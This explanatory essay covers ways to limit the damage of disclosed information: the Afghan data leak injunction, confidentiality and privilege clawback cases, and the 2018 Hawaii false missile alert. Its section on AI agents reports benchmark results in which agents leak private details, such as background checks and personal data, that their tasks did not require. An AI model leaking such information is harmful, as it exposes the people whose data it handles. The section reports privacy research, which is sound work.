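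A High Court judge decided in May 2024 to lift the order, but the Court of Appeal kept it in force. The order ended on 15 July 2025, when the defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that the secret scheme had cost about £400 million and would cost about £850 million in total. About 4,500 people had reached Britain through the scheme or were on their way.

Healey had commissioned a review from Paul Rimmer, a retired official. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban were unlikely to target people merely for being on the list, partly because the Taliban already had other sources of information about them. He also suggested that the government's reaction, including the super-injunction, might have made the list seem more valuable. The firm takes the same risk, on a far smaller scale, if it asks the supplier to disregard its budget.

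The order could not make anyone who had seen the spreadsheet forget it. It could only keep news of the leak from people who had not yet heard, including most of the Afghans on the list, who therefore could not take precautions for almost two years. Nobody can say with confidence whether the secrecy saved lives, because it is unclear what the Taliban had seen.

The relocations helped in a different way. The government changed the facts that made the information dangerous, as people do when they change a leaked password. An address in Kabul is of little use to the Taliban once the family has left, though relatives who stay behind may still be in danger.

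### What a duty of confidence can still protect

In English law, a person who receives information in confidence must not misuse it or pass it on without permission. This duty can arise from a written agreement or from the circumstances, for instance when a stranger opens a misdirected email that is plainly confidential. Courts can enforce the duty with an injunction (an order to do or not do something) or order someone who has broken it to pay money. The recipient still knows the information, but the law limits what they may do with it and so helps keep it from people who have not yet received it.

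A court has much less to protect once information is widely available. In the 1980s the British government tried to stop newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, the book was on sale in the United States and travellers had brought copies home. In 1988 the Lords refused to continue the injunctions because the contents were no longer secret. They did make the *Sunday Times* give up its profits from an extract it had printed shortly before the book appeared in America.

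People can keep some privacy even after information about them is no longer secret. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the Supreme Court kept an injunction in place for a married celebrity, although newspapers abroad had already named him and anyone could find his name online. The court reasoned that coverage in English newspapers would intrude further on him and his family, even if it told many readers nothing new. In the possible-situations model, such coverage might remove few possibilities for each reader, but it could still turn something many people knew privately into common knowledge.

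An injunction also works only where a court can enforce it. In 2011 many people on social media named a footballer whose identity was protected by an injunction. John Hemming, a member of Parliament, then named him in a debate there, where the law protects what members say.

The firm in the purchasing email would have a weak claim to confidentiality because it volunteered its budget and did not ask the supplier to keep it private. If a confidentiality agreement had covered the negotiations, the firm might be able to stop the supplier from giving the figure to competitors. It would have much more trouble stopping the sales manager from thinking of €21 when pricing the next order, or proving that this had happened. The judges' results suggest that even a manager who tried to ignore the number might fail.

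Wistrich and colleagues recommended that courts assign settlement talks and the trial to different judges. Similarly, a supplier could agree to have someone who has not seen the email prepare the next quote. This works only if few people have read the email and they do not tell the person preparing the quote what it says.

### How often AI agents reveal confidential details

Researchers who test whether AI agents keep information private often use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*. On this view, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the information originated. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), patients may expect their medical data to go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. An agent that writes emails therefore has to consider who will receive a fact as well as how sensitive it is.

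*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests. PrivacyLens (2024) questioned language models about privacy and examined single actions, while AgentDAM (2025) tested whether web agents used or disclosed private information that their task did not require. *AgentCIScope* instead gives agents whole office tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, an HR employee asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check among the files and includes it in the update, although the manager does not need it.

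The test has 936 such tasks, all with invented people and data. An item counts as private only if a language model, asked to judge as three people with different attitudes to privacy, agrees each time that sharing it would be wrong, and if a further check against the text of a privacy law confirms this. The agent must be able to finish the task without disclosing the item. Another language model then reads what the agent sent or wrote and looks for leaks. Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents, each a combination of a language model and a framework, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Six of them show the range:

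| Agent | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

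High task completion did not prevent leaks. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leaked most often, completed 99%. The framework also mattered. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code.

These percentages don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to tempt agents into saying too much, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenClaw, had already leaked something. They also didn't show the tested agents the privacy rules. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates, although a different choice of tasks might have changed the ranking.

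Some agents can do such tasks discreetly. Goel and Gurevych's *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives examples of agents leaking information while scheduling a meeting or discussing a login fault. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the same two tasks without a leak.

The agents in *AgentCIScope* were best at protecting obviously sensitive information. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. The test covered personal data, not trade secrets like the firm's budget. Still, "€21" looks more like a booking detail than a card number. The figure doesn't look secret, so an agent would have to understand the negotiation to see why the supplier shouldn't have it.

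Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code leaked information in about a third of the tasks on the first attempt, and in nearly half of them at least once in five attempts. This matters to a firm whose agent writes to suppliers every day. An agent that doesn't leak in one trial of a task may still leak the next time, and a single leak is enough for a supplier to learn the firm's budget.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) proposes that agents, while planning a task, work out who will receive which information, instead of relying on a filter to check the finished text. For the purchasing email, such a plan would leave out the budget and list only what the supplier needs to know: that the firm accepts the quote, how many units it wants and when the deposit will arrive.

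## Privileged documents sent by mistake and the limits of clawback

The law protects a firm's correspondence with its lawyers more strongly than it protects the firm's budget. Suppose the purchasing agent attaches the wrong file to its email, and the supplier receives a memo in which the firm's lawyer explains why the firm would probably lose a dispute about an earlier delivery. *Attorney–client privilege*, the right to keep such communications out of legal proceedings, would ordinarily protect the memo. The firm may lose that right by disclosing the memo, a loss called *waiver*. It may also be able to make a *clawback*, a legal demand that the supplier return or destroy the memo and not use it.

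### Why disclosure normally ends privilege

Privilege allows people to be frank with their lawyers. It generally covers only communications that client and lawyer make in confidence and keep in confidence, according to the *Commentary on Protection of Privileged ESI* (2016) from The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute ("ESI" is electronically stored information). A client who shows such a communication to an opponent has given up that confidence, so American courts start from the rule that anyone who voluntarily hands over a privileged document waives the privilege in it. A deliberate disclosure can also waive privilege in other documents on the same subject, because a party could otherwise unfairly mislead the court by showing it only the lawyer's favourable letters.

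The general rule works badly for mistakes, which are hard to avoid in large lawsuits. During *discovery* in American lawsuits, each side must give the other its relevant documents, except privileged ones. Murphy (2011), in *Federal Rule of Evidence 502*, mentions a case in which one side handed over 2.3 million documents and claimed privilege for another 30,000.

American courts used to disagree about whether disclosing a privileged document by mistake waived the privilege. A few held that only an intentional disclosure did, a few held that any disclosure did, and most found a waiver if the sender had been careless and had not promptly asked for the document back. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that a mistaken disclosure in discovery automatically waived privilege for everything on the same subject. Litigants responded by paying lawyers to check every document. In 2008 Congress adopted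 the majority's approach to mistakes in Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver*. The rule also covers work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit.

### The American rules and whom they bind

Under Rule 502(b), a mistaken disclosure does not waive privilege if three conditions hold:

1. the disclosure was inadvertent;
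2. the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it;
3. the holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

The holder has to prove all three. If it does, the privilege survives in every federal and state court, including against people who had no part in the original case. A mistaken disclosure never waives privilege in other documents on the same subject.

Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it does not cover the memo attached to the purchasing email. A court would apply whatever other law governed the case to decide whether the firm had waived privilege. The rule would apply if an agent preparing the firm's documents for a federal lawsuit had included the memo among them.

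Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection. A federal judge may order in advance that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege, and the order also binds other courts and people outside the case. The judge can issue it without the parties' agreement and can protect them however little care they took. The parties can then agree to a "quick peek", in which each side looks through the other's files before anyone has checked them for privilege. The Sedona Conference quotes the federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck, who considered it malpractice for a lawyer not to seek a 502(d) order. But an order in one case does not protect a separate disclosure of the same document in another.

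The parties can also agree on how to handle privileged documents sent by mistake, but under Rule 502(e) the agreement binds only them unless a judge makes it part of an order. If the firm and the supplier agreed during a lawsuit to return each other's privileged documents, a customer that later sued the firm could still argue that the firm had waived its privilege.

None of this specifies what a recipient should do when a clawback demand arrives. In federal civil cases, that is the job of Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Murphy reproduces. The sender notifies any party that received the document in discovery and explains the claim of privilege. The recipient then has to:

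- promptly return, destroy or *sequester* (set aside) the document and any copies;
- stop using or disclosing it until a judge resolves the claim;
- take reasonable steps to retrieve it from anyone to whom the recipient has already disclosed it.

A recipient who disputes the claim can give the document to the judge under seal, and the sender has to preserve it in the meantime. The committee that drafted this procedure stressed that the procedure does not determine whether the sender has waived privilege. A recipient may therefore have to give up a document for months and then get it back.

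Rule 4.4(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct creates a separate duty. A lawyer who receives a document and knows, or reasonably should know, that it was sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender. The rule does not itself require the lawyer to return the document. The Model Rules become binding only when a state adopts them, sometimes with changes. They apply to lawyers, so the supplier's sales manager would have no such duty under them.

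### Why Arena's fast letter failed

In 2022 a group of investment companies known as Arena lent Max McDermott $10 million for his property businesses. Arena later accused him of misusing the money, sued him and reported him to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors asked for relevant documents that were not privileged. In December 2024 Arena gave them about 22,000 documents, around 5,400 of which were privileged.

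The prosecutors charged McDermott in September 2025 and passed the documents to him as part of the criminal case. He then wanted to use eleven of them in civil litigation. When the prosecutors told Arena this on 9 February 2026, it claimed privilege over nine of the eleven. It sent the prosecutors a clawback letter within 24 hours, and within three weeks it had identified the other privileged documents. It then asked the court to make McDermott and the prosecutors return or destroy them all.

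In *United States of America v. Max McDermott*, the New York federal judge Arun Subramanian refused on 10 August 2026 to let Arena claw back the documents. Nobody disputed that they would ordinarily be privileged, but Arena had not met the second condition, taking reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

Arena's lawyers had hired a company to search the files for terms that suggested privilege. They told the company to mark a document as *not* privileged if it contained one of those terms and also one of seven others, including "McDermott" and the names of his lawyers. They wanted to avoid withholding ordinary correspondence between Arena and McDermott, but the instruction also released what Arena and its own lawyers had written to each other about McDermott. About 1,900 of the released documents were between Arena and the outside lawyers who ran the review. The lawyers could have told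 the company to search for the names only in the address fields of emails.

A check of the results should have exposed the problem. One lawyer asked for a sample of 50 documents, but Arena offered no statement from that lawyer that anyone had reviewed them. Since 24% of the documents were privileged, a random sample of 50 would contain about 12 privileged ones, with roughly a one in a million chance of containing none. Subramanian concluded that the lawyer either had not done the check or lacked proper training or supervision. McDermott's expert, Maura Grossman, thought 2,400 documents would be a reasonable sample. Arena had time to read that many, because it was producing the documents voluntarily and the prosecutors had set no deadline.

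Arena pointed to its precautions. It had told its lawyers to withhold privileged material and given them a thorough list of search terms, the lawyers had run the searches, and a cover letter had stated that no mistake would waive privilege. Subramanian accepted that each step was reasonable but held that the steps had to be reasonable "in the aggregate". He compared Arena to a skydiver who makes every preparation except checking that the pack contains a parachute. Arena also could not excuse the mistake by blaming the people to whom it had outsourced the review.

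The speed of the letter mattered only to the third condition, which Subramanian never reached. Before 2008, many courts used a balancing test that let a judge weigh a quick response against poor precautions, but under Rule 502(b) a sender that fails any one condition loses. Arena sent the letter within a day of hearing about the problem, but this was about 14 months after it had produced the documents, and by then McDermott had them as well.

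### Missing a warning

*United States ex rel. Omni Healthcare, Inc. v. MD Spine Solutions LLC* (Cabell, 2024) describes a different mistake, made by the medical testing company MD Labs. The company gave federal investigators its last set of documents in December 2020. On 6 April 2021, a government lawyer sent the company's lawyers three emails in about an hour, naming 12 documents that looked privileged. The company's lawyers clawed back those 12 and did not check the rest.

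Omni Healthcare, which was suing MD Labs on the government's behalf, later obtained the documents from the government. MD Labs found out in November 2023, when Omni used some of them at a *deposition*, a session in which lawyers question a witness before trial. Within about a week, MD Labs tried to claw back 639 documents, and it eventually claimed privilege for 613. Cabell, a magistrate judge in Massachusetts, ruled that MD Labs had waived privilege in all of them.

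Cabell was unimpressed by the precautions, since MD Labs appeared to have done the first check itself without its lawyers. He also gave considerable weight to the delay. The three emails suggested that the government lawyer was finding privileged documents while reading through the files, so the company should have suspected that there were more. The official note to the Federal Rules of Evidence does not require a sender to recheck everything it has produced, but does require it to follow up obvious signs of a mistake. MD Labs had been trying to settle the case and did not want to spend money on documents that might never matter. Cabell sympathised, but did not accept this as an excuse for waiting more than two and a half years.

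The 613 documents made up only 0.7% of the 91,202 that MD Labs had produced, so a small error rate does not guarantee that privilege will survive. A small sample would not have reliably revealed the problem either. At that rate, a random sample of 50 documents has about a 71% chance of containing no privileged ones. For a sample of 2,400, the chance is less than one in a million.

### When careful review looks intentional

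In *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that Amazon could not take back three documents it had released by mistake in antitrust cases. Amazon had first withheld the documents as privileged. After the plaintiffs challenged many of its privilege claims, it reviewed about 100,000 documents again over eight months. It then released two of the three documents in full and the other with parts blacked out. It noticed the mistake only when the plaintiffs attached the documents to a court filing in February 2025.

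Amazon blamed human error, but Chun held that it had failed the first condition because it had produced the documents intentionally. Amazon had told him that more than 200 lawyers had taken part in the second review and examined documents individually, but it had not explained how they had misclassified these three. In Chun's view, a party that makes a judgement about a document and later regrets it cannot call the disclosure inadvertent.

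The law firm King & Spalding objected in *Washington District Court Limits Litigants' Ability to Claw Back Privileged Documents* (2025) that this punishes a company for taking the care that the second condition requires. The objection has some force, because a reviewer who misreads a memo and marks it for release intends to release the memo but not to give up a privilege. In a review of 100,000 documents, a few such errors are almost certain. Another federal court had let Apple claw back documents after a similar second review in a case brought by Epic Games. That court appears to have considered the size of the review and Apple's procedures as well as its intent. Chun noted that Apple had reviewed 54,000 documents in only a few weeks.

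Amazon asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit for a writ of *mandamus*, an exceptional order directing a lower court to correct an error before the case ends. The court refused on 25 June 2025 in *In re Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), because Amazon had not shown a "clear and indisputable right" to the writ. In its one-page order, the court left Chun's ruling in place without discussing what "inadvertent" means or endorsing his reasoning.

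The three conditions applied only because of how the parties worded their agreements. Under an earlier court-approved protocol, made under Rule 502(d), producing a document would not waive privilege. A later protective order also invoked Rule 502(b), and Chun held that this order governed documents that Amazon had reviewed before releasing them. In his answer to the mandamus petition, also titled *De Coster v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), he pointed out that Amazon had agreed to clearer wording a few months earlier in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

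In that FTC case, an order covered disclosures whether "inadvertent or otherwise" and stated that Rule 502(b) "does not apply", according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. Because the order was already in place when Amazon mistakenly released documents after a second review, Chun let the company keep its privilege and claw them back in September 2025. The plaintiffs had cited *De Coster*, in which he treated similar mistakes by Amazon differently. He granted two of Amazon's three requests, as eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests* (2025) reports, but reached a different result for documents that Amazon had given the FTC before the lawsuit began.

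### How England treats the same mistake

English law depends more on what the recipient should have realised. Under Rule 31.20 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that has inspected a privileged document because of its opponent's mistake may use it only with the court's permission. In *Al Fayed v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2002), the Court of Appeal explained that once the recipient has inspected a document, it is usually too late for the sender to get it back. A court may still step in if the mistake was obvious, meaning that the recipient's solicitor recognised it or a reasonable solicitor would have.

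Success in England can therefore depend on how obvious the mistake was rather than on how careful the sender was. This approach might have helped Arena with the 1,900 communications with its own outside lawyers, since a lawyer reading them would probably have wondered why Arena had handed them over.

### Copies, evidence and knowledge

A successful clawback can get copies returned, within limits. Arena's documents had passed from its lawyers to the prosecutors and then to McDermott, and each transfer created more copies to find. In a civil case, a recipient that has passed copies on only has to take reasonable steps to retrieve them. The return may also be temporary. MD Labs had to give the 613 documents back to Omni after losing the dispute.

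A clawback can also stop an opponent from using a document as evidence. If the court decides the dispute without seeing the lawyer's memo, the firm may be almost back where it was before sending it. But privilege protects the communication, not the facts it describes. If the memo mentions that the firm rejected a delivery without inspecting it, the supplier can still call a warehouse worker to testify about the delivery.

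The supplier may also have learned from the memo which worker to call, and no clawback can remove that knowledge. Amazon came close to asking the plaintiffs to forget what they had read when it told them to destroy every copy of its documents and to "expunge them from any work product reflecting the contents". The plaintiffs' lawyers can delete a paragraph from their notes, but they will still remember which questions worried Amazon's lawyers. Experiments by Wistrich and colleagues showed that even judges struggle to ignore such information.

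Courts and lawyers deal with this problem mainly by changing who works on the case. According to MD Labs, the government offered to have a separate "filter team" screen out privileged documents so that the investigators would never read them. MD Labs turned the offer down. If the wrong lawyers have already read a document, a court can remove them. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors Corp.* (2007), the Supreme Court of California upheld the disqualification of lawyers and expert witnesses after one of the lawyers used an opposing lawyer's private notes. Their replacements could start without that knowledge, but the client had to find new lawyers at considerable cost.

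### Reasonable steps when an AI agent sends the document

None of these cases involved an AI agent, so they are only analogies for how a court might treat one. Suppose the firm is defending a federal lawsuit and has an agent select the documents to produce. The agent wrongly decides that the lawyer's memo should be produced and sends it to the other side.

The firm could argue that the disclosure was inadvertent because no person there decided to release the memo. But if the firm had assured the court that its agent analysed every document individually for privilege, the other side could use Chun's reasoning to argue that the release was a considered decision, as Amazon's was. Whether a court would treat the agent's classification as the firm's own judgement depends partly on when the law attributes an agent's acts to its principal.

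The firm would also have to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. Under the official note to the Federal Rules of Evidence, written in 2007, a party that screens documents with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may have acted reasonably, depending on the circumstances. In Arena's case, people told the software to look for the wrong things and did not check the results. A firm could make the same kind of mistake in its written instructions to an agent, and Subramanian, who did not let Arena blame its lawyers, would presumably not let the firm blame its agent.

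Courts also judge precautions by the risks a party could foresee when it took them. Agents often disclosed personal details in tests by Guo and colleagues, which makes it harder for a firm to claim that it could not have foreseen such a leak. The tests did not cover privileged documents, so a firm has reason to test its own agent first, for instance on files that its lawyers already know to be privileged or not.

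Other sensible steps follow from what went wrong in the court cases. The firm could keep its lawyers' files in a folder that the agent cannot open. It could also hold the agent's selection until a lawyer has read a random sample large enough to catch rare errors. Asking the same agent to check its own work would probably add less. MD Labs relied partly on the government's promise to search the documents again with the same terms, and Cabell observed that repeating a search on the same documents should give the same results. A language model's answers can vary from one check to the next, but it may well make the same mistake about a memo both times.

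The third condition raises a less familiar problem if the agent's log records that it sent a file from the lawyer's folder, but nobody at the firm reads the log for a month. The other side could argue that the log entry was an obvious sign of a mistake and that the firm should have responded when it appeared. The firm would reply that it acted as soon as a person knew. The cases support both arguments, since Arena learned of its error from the prosecutors, whereas MD Labs had received a warning and failed to follow it up.

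A well-drafted order under Rule 502(d) would avoid most of these arguments in a federal lawsuit, because privilege would survive without the court examining the firm's intentions or precautions. The firm cannot get such an order for its agent's routine emails to suppliers, because there is no case before a court. If the agent attaches the lawyer's memo to one of those emails, the firm has to rely on the general law of waiver and on the supplier's willingness to delete the memo.

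## The 2018 Hawaii missile alert and other false mass broadcasts

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. An emergency agency can warn more than a million people within seconds, and many of them will act before it can tell them that the warning was false. The firm that sent the purchasing email had only one recipient, the supplier, and could telephone to explain a mistake.

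### A drill that one officer took for an attack

American officials can warn the public through two systems. The Emergency Alert System interrupts radio and television, while Wireless Emergency Alerts make mobile phones sound a distinctive tone and display a short message. State and local agencies send alerts to both through a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates.

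Hawaii began preparing for a North Korean missile attack in 2017. General Arthur Logan, director of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, described the planning at a hearing in Honolulu (transcript in Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2025). A missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive, and the military would need about five minutes to work out where it was heading. That left 15 minutes, so the agency concentrated first on warning people quickly. It put off planning how to respond to an attack, and it had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

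In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) described the morning in detail to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets technical rules for both alert systems. The night supervisor decided to hold a surprise drill during the 8 a.m. shift change. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing staff and so was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor telephoned the day shift's officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle followed the script for a real alert, including the words "This is not a drill."

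Three officers received the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed that a missile was coming. The others who heard the recording knew it was an exercise. The officer at the terminal picked the real missile alert from a menu that also listed the tests. The software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes. At 8:07, phones across Hawaii showed this message:

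> BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) blamed human error in a statement that day and described the alert as a test that had gone out across the state. Two weeks later, MPR News (2018) reported the FCC's preliminary finding that the officer had not chosen the wrong menu item by accident. The finding relied on the officer's written statement because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. Wiley therefore did not vouch for it, but he noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "This is not a drill".

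Different safeguards would have stopped the two kinds of mistake. Wiley criticised the software for asking the same question before a test and a real alert, and for not showing the text again. A clearer question might stop someone who has clicked on the wrong template, but it would probably not stop someone who is sure that a missile is coming. A second person might. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) pointed out that only the officer who sent the alert had mistaken the drill for an attack, so requiring a colleague's approval would have prevented the false alert.

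### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency discovered the mistake within about a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. Wiley's timeline shows what it did next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's phone sounds |
| 8:09 | Logan tells Governor David Ige that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | Logan tells Pacific Command that there is no missile, which it already knows; the agency also tells the Honolulu police |
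| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency announces on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | Ige shares the announcement on Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | The agency calls FEMA |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones, radio and television |

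The agency said in its statement that it canceled the alert at 8:13. Ige said he could not post on Twitter earlier because he did not know his password.

Twenty minutes passed before staff met to discuss sending a correction through the systems that had carried the alert. They spent much of that time telling county officials and broadcasters about the mistake. They then had to select an *event code*, a label that identifies the kind of emergency. They chose "Civil Emergency Message" and called FEMA to check.

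At the Honolulu hearing, Representative Colleen Hanabusa gave the call to FEMA as one explanation for the delay, and Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner, agreed. The state agency did not need FEMA's permission. But the call took little time, since the agency got through on its second attempt and everyone agreed on the code within 45 seconds. Writing and sending the correction then took another 14 minutes. Maui Now quotes an FCC report that found the lack of preparation for a false alert "largely responsible for the 38-minute delay".

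### Why cancelling an alert does not correct it

The cancellation at 8:12 signaled phone networks and broadcasters' equipment to stop repeating the alert. This could keep the alert from reaching people whose phones had been off or out of range at 8:07, such as hikers and airline passengers. It did not help people who had already received the alert because, as Wiley explained, a cancellation does not remove an alert from a screen or send an "all clear".

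Even an email-style recall would have been a poor remedy, because people who had read the warning needed a new message telling them that there was no missile.

Chris Leonard, the president of the Hawaii Association of Broadcasters, pointed out to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that the alert systems could have delivered that message as quickly as the false one. A correction is technically just another alert, with its own event code and text. If the agency had written one in advance, it could have sent the correction at about the same time as the cancellation.

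The agency later wrote a template for correcting false alerts. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) was still considering whether to require mobile carriers nationwide to support an "all-clear" template.

*Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) described a new FCC requirement that alerts stay available on phones for 24 hours unless the user deletes them. This helps people who want to reread evacuation instructions, but it also makes corrections more important, because a false alert may still be on a phone long after the agency has cancelled it.

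### What the FCC found

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it. One officer could warn the entire state without a colleague's approval. Staff used the same screen and login for tests and real alerts, while other agencies commonly kept them separate. Hawaii also held an unusual number of surprise drills.

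The FCC recommended that two people approve any alert that would affect a large share of the population. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), the FCC also told agencies not to use phrases such as "This is not a drill" in tests, and to send corrections through the same systems as the original alert. Hawaii had already introduced a two-person rule and a faster way to cancel alerts.

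A second approval takes time, and officials have little of it when a missile may land in 15 minutes. They have longer to consider a tsunami. About ten days after the false alert, an earthquake off Alaska led to a tsunami warning at 11:40 p.m. Hawaii's officials gathered at their emergency centre, prepared to sound the sirens and waited for more information. The threat ended shortly after 1 a.m., and they had not sounded an alarm. Logan told the hearing that this showed the system worked, and Hanabusa replied that it had worked because nobody had sounded an alarm.

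The false missile alert also overloaded the telephone network. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) reports that many calls to 911, the emergency number, did not connect. Anyone calling about a heart attack that morning would have had to compete for a line with people asking about the missile. The agency's phone staff could not keep up with the calls. Logan reached the agency within a minute or two of the alert, but could not get through again.

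Jammed phone lines seem to have done more to stop the public from checking the warning than to stop Hawaii's emergency management agency from correcting it. The FCC found that congestion had not prevented the agency from contacting other authorities or FEMA. Agency employees also had access to services that give officials priority on crowded phone networks, but none reported using them during the 38 minutes before the correction. These findings give only limited support to the view of Senator Brian Schatz, who chaired the hearing, that officials would have corrected the alert much sooner if they had been able to reach each other.

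Some broadcasters acted before the agency sent its correction. TV Technology's *Missile Launch False Alarm Reveals Warning System Flaws* describes how a television employee named Humber tried to get an all-clear on the air. He could not reach the station's control room by phone, so he sent a text message, and the all-clear was on screen by 8:30.

### How people reacted

Hawaii had about 1.4 million residents and nearly 200,000 visitors that day. Leonard, who runs five radio stations, raced to his studios when he received the alert. He heard his own stations broadcast the warning telling drivers to pull over, and watched the cars ahead of him do so. The most widely seen image of the morning showed a father putting his child into a storm drain. The agency had no way to correct the alert before people began to act on it, although a correction at 8:12 would have spared them half an hour of fear.

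The alert also led to other signals that seemed to confirm it. A naval duty officer saw it and set off sirens at Pearl Harbor and another site, without first checking with a second duty officer as the rules required. Workers ran or drove off the Pearl Harbor base. Hanabusa recalled that a television station showed a banner reading "PACOM confirms", using the military's abbreviation for Pacific Command. Someone who read the alert, heard the sirens and saw the banner might reasonably have counted three independent sources, although all three resulted from the one officer's click that sent the alert.

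Phone companies and broadcasters could not have stopped the false alert because, as McGinnis explained, neither alert system lets them question whether an alert is genuine. Most of them passed this one on within seconds, and much of the alert system forwards messages automatically.

To study the public's reaction for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, Murthy and colleagues (2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with tweets from the 38 minutes after it. They sorted 14,530 posts by theme, excluding retweets. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was true and expressed fear. After it, they continued to share information and express fear, but they also condemned the mistake, complained that they had not known what to do and said that they distrusted the authorities.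 The tweets cannot show how common each reaction was among the people of Hawaii, some of whom were presumably looking for shelter instead of posting.

Jones and Silver (2020), in *This Is Not a Drill*, followed more than 14,000 Twitter users in Hawaii from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. They searched about 1.2 million posts for words associated with anxiety, such as "scared", and divided the users into three groups by how much anxiety they had expressed before the alert. The least anxious group took about 41 hours to settle after the alert, and the middle group took about 23. The most anxious group settled almost immediately, at a lower level of anxiety than before.

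Some of the most anxious users had probably just had a bad few weeks and would have become less anxious anyway, so their improvement does not show that the alert calmed them. Similarly, some of the least anxious users would have become more anxious without any alert. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, does not easily explain the sudden rise in anxiety during the alert, and the slow recovery suggests that the fear lasted well beyond the correction.

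### Other false warnings

The table compares Hawaii's alert with five others. Each time listed runs from the false warning to the first correction sent through the same kind of channel, except in the Nevada case.

| Warning | Cause | Audience | Time to correction | Channel of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency, United States, February 1971 | An operator sent the wrong tape during a test | Radio and television stations, some of which told the public | 40 minutes | News-agency wires |
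| Missile, Hawaii, January 2018 | An officer mistook a drill for an attack | About 1.6 million people | 38 minutes | Phone alert, radio and television |
| Missile, Japan, January 2018 | Staff at the public broadcaster NHK made an error with its online news system | Users of NHK's app and website | About 5 minutes | App and website, and also television |
| Nuclear incident at Pickering, Ontario, January 2020 | An officer running a test used the live system | The province of Ontario, with over 14 million people | 108 minutes | Phone alert, radio and television |
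| Wildfire evacuation, Los Angeles County, January 2025 | A technical fault sent a local warning to the whole county | About 10 million people | About 20 minutes | Phone alert |
| Earthquake in Nevada, December 2025 | The automatic system ShakeAlert reported an earthquake that had not happened | Phone users in Nevada and California | The same morning | Online announcement |

The Ontario mistake closely resembled Hawaii's. An officer was testing the alert system at a change of shift and believed the test was using the training version. The officer did not intend to warn anyone, so a clearly different training screen might have prevented the mistake. As in Hawaii, the authorities took far longer to agree on a correction than to discover they needed one.

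The 1971 case shows how security can slow down a correction. An operator at a military base in Colorado was supposed to send stations a routine test, but instead sent an order to interrupt their programmes for a national emergency, with the code word that proved it was genuine. Operators there sent several cancellations without the correct code word, which stations had been taught to distrust. They sent a valid one after 40 minutes. Accepting corrections from anyone would also be dangerous, because an enemy could cancel a real warning.

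In Los Angeles, the county meant the warning for residents near the Kenneth Fire, one of several wildfires burning that week, but it did not apply to most of the people who received it. The correction had to explain which fire the warning was about, because telling everyone to ignore it might have led people in real danger to stay at home. More mistaken alerts followed the next day, which made the correction harder to trust.

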